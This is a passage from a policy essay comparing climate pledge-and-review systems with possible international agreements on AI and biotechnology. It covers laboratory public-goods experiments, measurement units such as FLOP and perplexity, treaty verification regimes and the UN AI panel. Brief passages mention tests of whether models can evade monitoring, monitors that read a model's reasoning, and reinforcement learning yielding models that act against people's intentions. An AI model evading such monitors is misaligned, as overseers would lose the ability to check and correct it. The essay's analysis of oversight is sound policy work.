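Barrett argues that worldwide bans on cloning and genetic enhancement could count as public goods. Anomaly objects that everyone should be able to recognise a public good as a benefit, whatever their moral views, and that it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion on altering human genes. He adds that medical progress could make Barrett's warnings about danger obsolete. His objection is a serious problem for national pledges on embryo editing. A weak emissions target still serves the same aim as a strong one, whereas a country that promises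 to allow embryo editing under medical supervision has a different aim from one that promises to ban it.

Unequal access to benefits is the easiest of these problems for a pledge system because each country's efforts to share the benefits add to the others'. If one rich country trains laboratory staff in Kenya and another pays for equipment in Bolivia, both projects help even if a third country gives nothing, and no dangerous work moves to the country that refuses. This is true even though gene therapies and AI tools are not strictly public goods, since their owners can refuse to share them. The Paris Agreement shows that promised money can arrive late, but a delay doesn't undo the help already given.

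One set of national pledges would therefore have to deal with a danger that depends mostly on the states with the weakest controls, accident risks that add up across states, a moral disagreement and a shortage of aid. States could cover all four problems in one agreement, but each would need a different kind of commitment.

### Pledges and grades in an experiment

Even where efforts add up, a pledge system works only if publicity makes governments do more. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 39 groups of five students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

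The group did best if everyone gave everything, but each student was tempted to give nothing. Above 50 chips, each additional expensive chip lowered the chance of the loss by two percentage points. The chip cost the student who gave it €1 and was worth €0.45 to that student, €0.40 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. It was worth €2.25 to the group of five.

The students chose a group target, announced their own non-binding pledges and then contributed in two rounds. In three versions of the game, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, between the two rounds or at the end. A fourth version had no grades.

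In every version of the experiment, average pledges fell short of the targets, and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg found that grading affected what students proposed and pledged more than what they paid. Grading worked best when it came at the end. Those groups contributed 19% more than the groups without grades, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. Even this difference was of borderline statistical significance, though with about ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

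The difference between good and bad groups was much larger. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one had a free rider, defined as someone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 free riders. When the other members saw this, they gave less in the second round.

Students also graded themselves more generously than their partners graded them. When the grades came at the end, students gave themselves an average of 2.4, while their partners gave them 3.6. Governments would probably be just as generous when assessing their own safety rules.

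The experiment leaves out a lot, including voters, journalists and any difference between rich and poor players. But its review was stricter than the Paris Agreement's. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) recounts that some advocates wanted to grade national climate plans under the agreement, and governments refused. The students also knew exactly what everyone had contributed, which is rarely true of countries. At least one other laboratory test has found clearer benefits from pledge and review, so the small effect here isn't conclusive. Still, the result suggests that review alone won't change a determined free rider's behavior, and one free rider matters far more with a dangerous virus than with emissions.

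### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear of a catastrophe works as a motive only if people know where the danger begins. They had 400 students play in groups of ten, giving each student ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. When the students knew that everyone would lose €15 unless their group contributed 150 chips, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

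Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with the average group contributing only 77. Students in these groups pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold (15.8 chips each, compared with 14.7), but 82% of them gave less than they had pledged. Among students who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged.

Uncertainty about the threshold gave the students a financial reason to keep their chips, so dishonesty alone doesn't explain their choices. If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the others have given their share, a student who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student, and every chip given also pays the student €0.05.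 The total of €0.20 is less than the €1 saved by keeping the chip, so it makes sense for the student to keep it, even though giving it would be worth €2 to the group of ten.

Students have a reason to cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than L/(c − b), where L is the loss, c is the cost of each expensive chip and b is the payment per chip. With these amounts, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the formula with 500 students and five ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten eliminated the risk, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range just wider than the limit, every group failed.

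Better science could in principle bring states back within the limit. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute over ten rounds. The group's threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, and missing it cost players 90% of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 made little difference, but one that put it between $108 and $132 raised contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, compared with 42% without a warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

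These games were about a group's total effort, so they are closer to climate change than to a single leaked virus, but AI developers face a similar incentive. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. A developer who trains a slightly stronger model keeps the profit, while the whole world shares the small added risk. Each step can look reasonable even if everyone agrees that a dangerous level lies somewhere ahead. A promise to stop before that level does little good until someone can estimate where it is.

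### Early movers and falling costs

Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks that free riding is often the wrong thing to worry about. Many governments don't act on climate change because they see too little benefit in acting, whatever others do. The solution in that case is to make action more attractive over time. He calls this catalytic cooperation, and describes it by adding a term to the standard formula for what a state gains by acting:

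gain = v[P(A)] − c(a) + b(a)

Here A is the action that all states take together, P(A) is the public good it produces, and v is the value that this state places on that good. The state's own action, a, costs it c and brings it a private benefit b, such as cleaner air in its cities. Hale includes b, which the standard formula omits, and also lets c fall and b and v rise as total action grows. A few enthusiastic states can then start a process that eventually makes action worthwhile for reluctant ones, without any penalty.

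Wind power is his best example. Danish manufacturers built turbines for California in the 1980s, then Denmark and Germany subsidised them at home, and the German market helped Chinese producers grow. California, Denmark and Germany spent almost $3.6 billion on research and subsidies between 1970 and 2000, and the cost of wind power fell by 85%. Texas and China later installed more turbines than the pioneers, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the climate. The cost of solar cells fell by 75% between 2010 and 2015.

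None of this could happen in the Magdeburg experiments, where an expensive chip cost €1 however many chips other people had bought, so their results don't refute Hale's argument. He also argues that when states promise only what they would do anyway, one state's failure gives the others no reason to stop. No other country left after the American withdrawals, which supports him, whereas the students in the experiments gave up when they saw free riders. On the other hand, cheap solar power hasn't led most governments to set much tougher targets.

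Hale doesn't discuss safety research, but some of it could work the same way. If one country pays for a reliable test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, or for software that screens DNA orders, others can use it at little cost. Early movers would thus lower c for everyone. But such research is close to a best-shot good, because one good method can serve the whole world. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, states will be especially tempted to wait for someone else to pay for it.

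Solar power offers a clearer private benefit than safety work does. A country that installs solar panels gets electricity it wanted anyway and needs less coal. A laboratory that installs better containment gets the same experiments at a higher cost. Some safety work does pay for itself, since customers prefer AI models that follow instructions reliably. But a more reliable model is also more useful, so the developer may use the gain to build something more powerful. The precautionary research on bird flu was also dangerous in itself, which solar panels rarely are.

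Early movers in gene editing and AI have also made powerful methods cheaper for everyone who came later, including people who want to misuse them. In Hale's model, more participants are an advantage because a larger and more varied group is more likely to contain some who will act first. In the example of the ten laboratories, however, increasing the number of programmes to twenty, at 5% each, raises the joint risk from 40% to 64%.

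A catalytic approach is most likely to work when safety is built into equipment people already want. If the leading manufacturers of DNA synthesisers included screening in every machine, a laboratory in a country with no rules would get it by default and might not bother to remove it. This could greatly reduce the risk from carelessness, but it would do much less to stop a government that wants the dangerous capability for itself. Hale says his model doesn't fit nuclear proliferation, because the stakes of free riding are too high.

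## Measuring and checking what states do

States need a way to tell who is keeping their promises. For emissions, governments share a unit and have agreed how to count it, and scientists can check some of the results against measurements of the atmosphere. None of the converging technologies has all three, and in December 2026 two leading AI companies were still arguing about what to measure.

### What makes tonnes comparable

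Countries emit several greenhouse gases, which trap different amounts of heat and last for different lengths of time. To add them up, a government multiplies the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of that gas causes over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide:

tonnes of CO₂ equivalent = (mass of gas 1 × its potential) + (mass of gas 2 × its potential) + …

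Under the Paris Agreement's rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over 100 years. Over 20 years it would count as about 84, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly. The figure therefore depends on the period chosen, and the longer period benefits countries with many cattle. This choice does little harm to comparisons as long as every country uses the same period.

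Governments measure few of their emissions directly. They estimate most of them by multiplying the amount of an activity by a standard factor, following guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For example, burning a million tonnes of typical hard coal in a power station emits about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Anyone with the same fuel statistics should get nearly the same answer, so experts can review the reports that countries file under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement.

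Outsiders also have their own evidence from satellites, which can spot large methane leaks, and from stations around the world that sample the air. The best example of its use is the case of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising again, although no government had declared any new production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there stepped up enforcement. But CFC-11 was an easy case because it has no natural sources. Forests and oceans exchange far more carbon dioxide with the air than people emit, so scientists can confirm the global total much better than any one country's share.

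Land use is the weakest part of the accounts. Governments generally credit themselves with all the carbon absorbed by forests they class as managed, even when the trees grow faster only because there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Global models treat much of that absorption as natural. The two methods differ by several billion tonnes a year, and a heavily forested country can appear close to its target mainly because of how it counts forest carbon. Self-reporting causes other errors. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the energy sector emitted about 70% more methane than governments reported. National totals also leave out international flights and shipping, and governments can choose not to report military emissions.

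Some governments pledge an absolute cut in emissions and others a cut per dollar of economic output, but analysts can convert both into tonnes, add them up and compare the total with the emissions that a given warming limit allows. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, and about as much in 2026 as in 1990.

### Compute and test scores

The most common measure for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most rely on it. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and chips are physical goods with few suppliers, so governments can find and count them. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with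 more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. The thresholds in the proposed agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so their advocates disagree widely about how much compute is dangerous.

Developers keep learning to do more with less compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

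The disclosure complicates treaties based on compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for them. At least one such plan assumes that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model, so that developers could safely publish their methods. If better methods make smaller clusters sufficient, some unwatched clusters could train such a model too. A reply to the post pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more compute. That is a fair caution, but the danger represented by 10²⁵ FLOP still grows every year, unlike that of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

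Tests measure what a model can do instead of what went into it, but they become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test published in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A treaty limit based on MMLU scores would have become useless in about five years.

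The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which should last longer than any single test. But index points can't be added up like tonnes of emissions. Two models that score 70 are not equivalent to one that scores 140, so nobody could total a country's points and compare them with a global limit. A general score also can't show whether a model is dangerous in any particular way.

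Developers test for specific dangers, such as help with weapons, but Scholefield and colleagues describe these evaluations as immature. Small changes to the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can list every harmful situation in advance. They cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests with clearer results, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts do the work.

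### OpenAI and Anthropic on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N places in a new text, then:

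log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

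He expects further transformative abilities when models reach a score of 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know which ones. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible standard is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. As with a climate pledge, companies would measure themselves and commit voluntarily, but they would share one limit instead of each choosing its own.

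Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He is the company's chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks and reward it for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

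| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's data also support Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

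Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, he argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of the post's concerns, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

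The two companies' scores aren't comparable yet either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard. A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own data. Comparing them properly would require a common text that no developer had trained on, and somebody all of them trusted to keep it secret.

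Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would add a score for overall capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors embedded in the companies to check the numbers. This is probably the better plan, but its four measures have no common unit. Once governments have chosen a time period, physics largely determines how many tonnes of carbon dioxide equal a tonne of methane. Nothing comparable determines how much skill at evading monitors equals a given acceleration of research, so states would have to negotiate the weights or set a separate limit for each measure.

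### Counting orders, laboratories and patients

Many activities in biology could be counted, and the records would be useful, but the totals would not measure risk. Manufacturers could report how many orders for synthetic DNA they receive, screen and refuse. Governments could report how many laboratories they license to handle dangerous pathogens. Doctors could enter every gene-editing trial in a registry like the one the World Health Organization's committee proposed.

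The number of laboratories in a country is a poor measure of its risk. Using the invented risks from the earlier example of ten laboratories, a country with twenty careful laboratories, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, has a joint risk of about 2%, while a country with a single careless one has a risk of 5%. If a treaty counted laboratories, the first country would look twenty times as dangerous as the second. Counting only laboratories with the strictest containment wouldn't solve the problem, because the scientists who altered the bird flu virus in 2011 worked one level below that.

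DNA orders vary even more. Nearly all of them are harmless, but one that contains part of a lethal virus could matter more than all the others combined. The number of refused orders is also ambiguous. A manufacturer that refuses fifty orders a year may have dangerous customers or just good screening, and its refusals would fall to zero if it stopped screening.

A registry of clinical gene editing depends on reports from the people with the most to hide. He Jiankui registered his trial in a Chinese registry in November 2018, months after implanting the edited embryos. Even a complete registry would count an edit to a sickle cell patient's blood cells the same as a heritable edit to an embryo.

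Quantity can also be a poor measure of risk in nanotechnology and neurotechnology. States could measure nanomaterials in kilograms, but particles of the same substance can be more or less toxic depending on their size, shape and coating. States could count brain implants, but a company with brain recordings from a million headset users may threaten privacy more than a hospital that implants a few hundred devices.

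### From declaration to finding

States can verify a promise without a unit as broad as the tonne, but it is easier when they have something to weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't secretly making nuclear weapons. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy to worry about. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works with tonnes of listed chemicals. Pathogens are much harder to verify because a scientist can grow a large stock from one vial and destroy it again, so inspectors learn very little from the quantity in the freezer on the day they visit.

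Verification usually begins with a state declaring what it has and where. Inspectors then need data to compare with the declaration, such as accounting records and camera recordings. They visit the declared sites to check that the records are true. If someone suspects an undeclared site, there has to be a way to challenge the state and inspect that site too. Finally, an organization has to make a finding and report it to whoever can respond.

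| Step | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) | Biological Weapons Convention | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nuclear material and sites | Listed chemicals, stocks and plants | Yearly forms, which many parties don't send | Emissions and progress, every two years |
| Data access | Accounts, seals and cameras | Plant records | None | Methods and figures behind the report |
| Inspection | Routine | Routine | None | Expert review |
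| Challenge | Special inspections | Short-notice inspection at another party's request | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | None over a missed target |
| Finding | Board reports to the Security Council | Members can suspend a party's rights | No inspectorate to make one | Committee can find that a document is missing |

A regime can have all five steps and still miss a secret programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several weapons regimes and the cases in which states broke the rules. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The agency then inspected, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying,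 but the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway, and Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions returned.

Inspections can also stop. The United States and Russia used to check each other's nuclear forces under a series of treaties on strategic weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last of these treaties, New START, six months later. Both governments promised to respect its limits, but neither could fully confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

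The chemical weapons regime gives its members the strongest right to challenge one another, yet none asked for a challenge inspection in the regime's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another openly, or afraid of finding nothing. In Syria, the OPCW relied instead on investigations into alleged attacks. It found that the government had used chemical weapons, and its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

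The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme after joining, and the rest of the world learned of it from defectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States abandoned the talks on inspections in 2001 partly because it feared exposing companies' confidential information. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running illegal biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Western governments called the accusation baseless and the Council refused, but the convention had no trusted inspectorate whose findings could have settled the matter.

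The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate in 2026. Its support unit has about four staff, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2022 the convention's members created a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other subjects, and told it to finish before their next review conference, which is due by 2027. States would still have to negotiate and ratify whatever the group recommends.

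### Checking an agreement on AI

AI verification researchers have drawn heavily on nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that take lessons from it. Several compare advanced chips to uranium and plutonium because all three are scarce physical inputs that states could track. Critics reply that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop most of it, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it can also show which nuclear methods won't work for AI.

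Enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs is a sign that a state may want a weapon, but a chip training a dangerous AI model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the computing time it uses, recording the purpose, chip type and model for each job. The company would then publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, this share is 66% without an agreement. With one, it is 20%, and 51% of computing time goes to serving customers. They argue that company records alone wouldn't be reliable enough, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Of the AI measures, hours of chip time are the closest equivalent to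 tonnes of greenhouse gas, because they can be added up across companies. However, someone would still have to decide which research counts as making models more capable, and companies would dispute those decisions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. This modest standard is probably the right one, because no regime in the table offers certainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks. Some rely on chips or devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers whom their own governments might try to silence. The layers are meant to compensate for one another, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system.

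Much of the technology still needs development. The checks also work best on large clusters, and Anthropic's disclosure about compute suggests that smaller clusters will matter sooner than many of these researchers assumed. For a while, people may be more important than hardware. Defectors and opposition groups exposed the worst violations of the nuclear and biological treaties, and an auditor or employee inside an AI company can notice things that counting chips would not reveal.

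### What several technologies could share

FLOP, DNA orders and brain implants have no common unit, so an agreement covering several technologies couldn't have a single total like the one governments examine in the global stocktake. States could still share some checking systems that don't depend on a common unit.

Inspectors are the hardest part to share. A chemist who can recognise traces of a nerve agent has no particular skill at judging whether an AI training record is genuine. But inspectors in every field need a legal right of entry, secure ways to store evidence, and strict rules on trade secrets. The trade secret rules matter a great deal because fears about confidential information contributed heavily to the failure in 2001. One organisation could provide all of this and send specialists from separate teams. It could also employ computing experts to visit both AI companies and biology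 laboratories, since both keep most of their records digitally.

Reporting formats are easier to standardize. Every report could begin with the same page, stating who runs a facility, which authority supervises it, what has changed since the last report and whether anyone independent has checked. Technical annexes would differ by field. Small governments would have less paperwork to learn, and officials could notice when the same company appeared in both the AI and biology reports.

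Incident reporting is the strongest case for sharing a system between AI and biotechnology oversight. If a model gives someone dangerous help with a virus, the person who discovers it may not know whether to call an AI regulator or a health ministry, and both need to hear about it. The Paris Call's signatories have promised to share information about serious AI incidents, and the World Health Organization's committee wanted a confidential way to report illegal gene editing, so a joint channel would mostly connect existing plans. It would need to be separate from the body that makes findings against states, because governments and companies will report fewer accidents if each report can become evidence against them. Nobody should rank countries by the number of incidents they report, because that would also discourage reporting by putting the most honest countries last.

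## Assessing risks and revising rules in time

New evidence about a danger protects people only once states change a rule in response. In climate policy this takes years, because scientists, governments and the conference of the parties act one after another. States can change rules under several other treaties in months, but many governments have resisted adopting even a basic voting rule for the climate talks.

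### From a finding to a climate target

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, relies on volunteer scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval is slow, but a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dispute it later in negotiations.

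In the last complete cycle, scientists had to get a paper accepted by January 2021 for the IPCC to consider it in its report on physical science. The IPCC published that report in August 2021 and the cycle's final summary in March 2023. The parties drew on both for the global stocktake that December. The NDCs that were supposed to respond to the stocktake were due in February 2025, four years after the cut-off for papers, and most governments missed the deadline.

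Governments can also obstruct the process. In 2015 the parties asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming. When it was ready in 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" it. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree on whether the IPCC should finish its next reports in time for the 2028 stocktake.

Lack of evidence explains little of the longer delay. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and states adopted the framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Perlo points out that states agreed to the convention and the Kyoto Protocol before the scientific consensus became extremely strong, which he dates to 2001. States spent most of the 23 years between the convention and Paris arguing about who should do what. He wants governments to draft an AI agreement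 now, so that they have a text ready if a severe risk becomes concrete. They would not know in advance which risk that will be, but they could at least settle the procedures.

### How fast the technologies move

AI and biotechnology keep changing while states negotiate. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold. DNA sequencing has become cheaper more slowly. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022, which works out to an average fall of 1.8-fold a year.

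Falling prices matter to regulators because many rules are based on the assumption that only a few organisations can afford to do something dangerous. If a task costs $10,000 with today's AI and the price falls 13-fold a year, the task will cost about $60 in two years.

The top AI model's score on Epoch AI's capability index has also risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 70 points over one five-year NDC cycle, nearly seven times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and o3 (April 2025).

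### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has tried to make its assessment of AI faster than the IPCC's. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, and can also publish shorter briefs. They deal only with non-military AI, so a government's use of a biological AI model in a weapons laboratory would fall outside their remit.

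The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts at most two days. The panel presents its report there, and the meeting's co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue is for discussion and has no power to make rules.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which include the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel described much the same evidence dilemma as Bengio and colleagues, which is that clear evidence may come too late. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait.

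No finding by the UN panel requires governments to meet, vote or reply. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. By contrast, Wilson's proposed experts could have restricted a technology themselves, and even the advisory committee in Abbott's framework would have reported to a conference with the power to adopt protocols.

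The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded. The Dialogue's co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform a UN review of digital cooperation. During that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

The panel's independence also has a drawback. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that these countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, governments can't hold up a sentence in the panel's report as they can in an IPCC summary, but they haven't endorsed the report either.

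The United States is already hostile. The Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The panel is also not fully independent of companies, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding such people would have deprived the panel of knowledge that few academics have.

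### One panel or several

A panel on AI alone could miss a danger that depends on another field. Suppose a new AI model can design a dangerous virus that laboratories find hard to make, and then a new machine makes the virus easy to produce. If AI specialists who knew about the design sat on a separate panel from biologists who knew about the machine, each group might rate its own half of the problem as minor.

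Separate panels can find such links when asked to work together. Hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals, were a problem for both the ozone treaty and the climate treaty. In 2005 the IPCC and the ozone treaty's technical panel published a joint report on them. States didn't add these gases to the ozone treaty until 2016, eleven years after the report, so merging the panels would probably have saved little time.

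A single panel for all the converging technologies would also spread its experts thinly and could be slow. Forty members divided equally among AI, gene editing, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology would leave eight for each. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, took about three years to produce its 2024 assessment linking biodiversity, water, food, health and climate. A small joint group of AI and biology specialists, drawn from separate panels and able to publish at short notice, would identify the most likely combined risks more quickly. It would still miss risks from combinations to which no one had thought to assign specialists.

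### Treaties that change faster

The best-known shortcut for revising treaty rules is in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. At least every four years, the parties assess the science, technology and economics with advice from expert panels. They can then "adjust" the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit needs no ratification and binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

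The parties agreed the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London on 29 June 1990, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives almost the same interval for a later set, from 7 December 1995 to 5 August 1996. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but successive adjustments required them to stop by 1996, with a few exceptions. The parties have never had to use the vote, but the possibility of one gives a government that is blocking everyone else a reason to settle.

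Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

| Interval | Length | Fall in the cost of AI performance, at 13-fold a year | Fall in the cost of sequencing, at 1.8-fold a year |
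|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment of 1990, from agreement to effect | 8 months | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| One report of the UN panel on AI to the next | 1 year | 13-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Kigali Amendment, from agreement to effect | 2 years 2 months | 290-fold | 3.7-fold |
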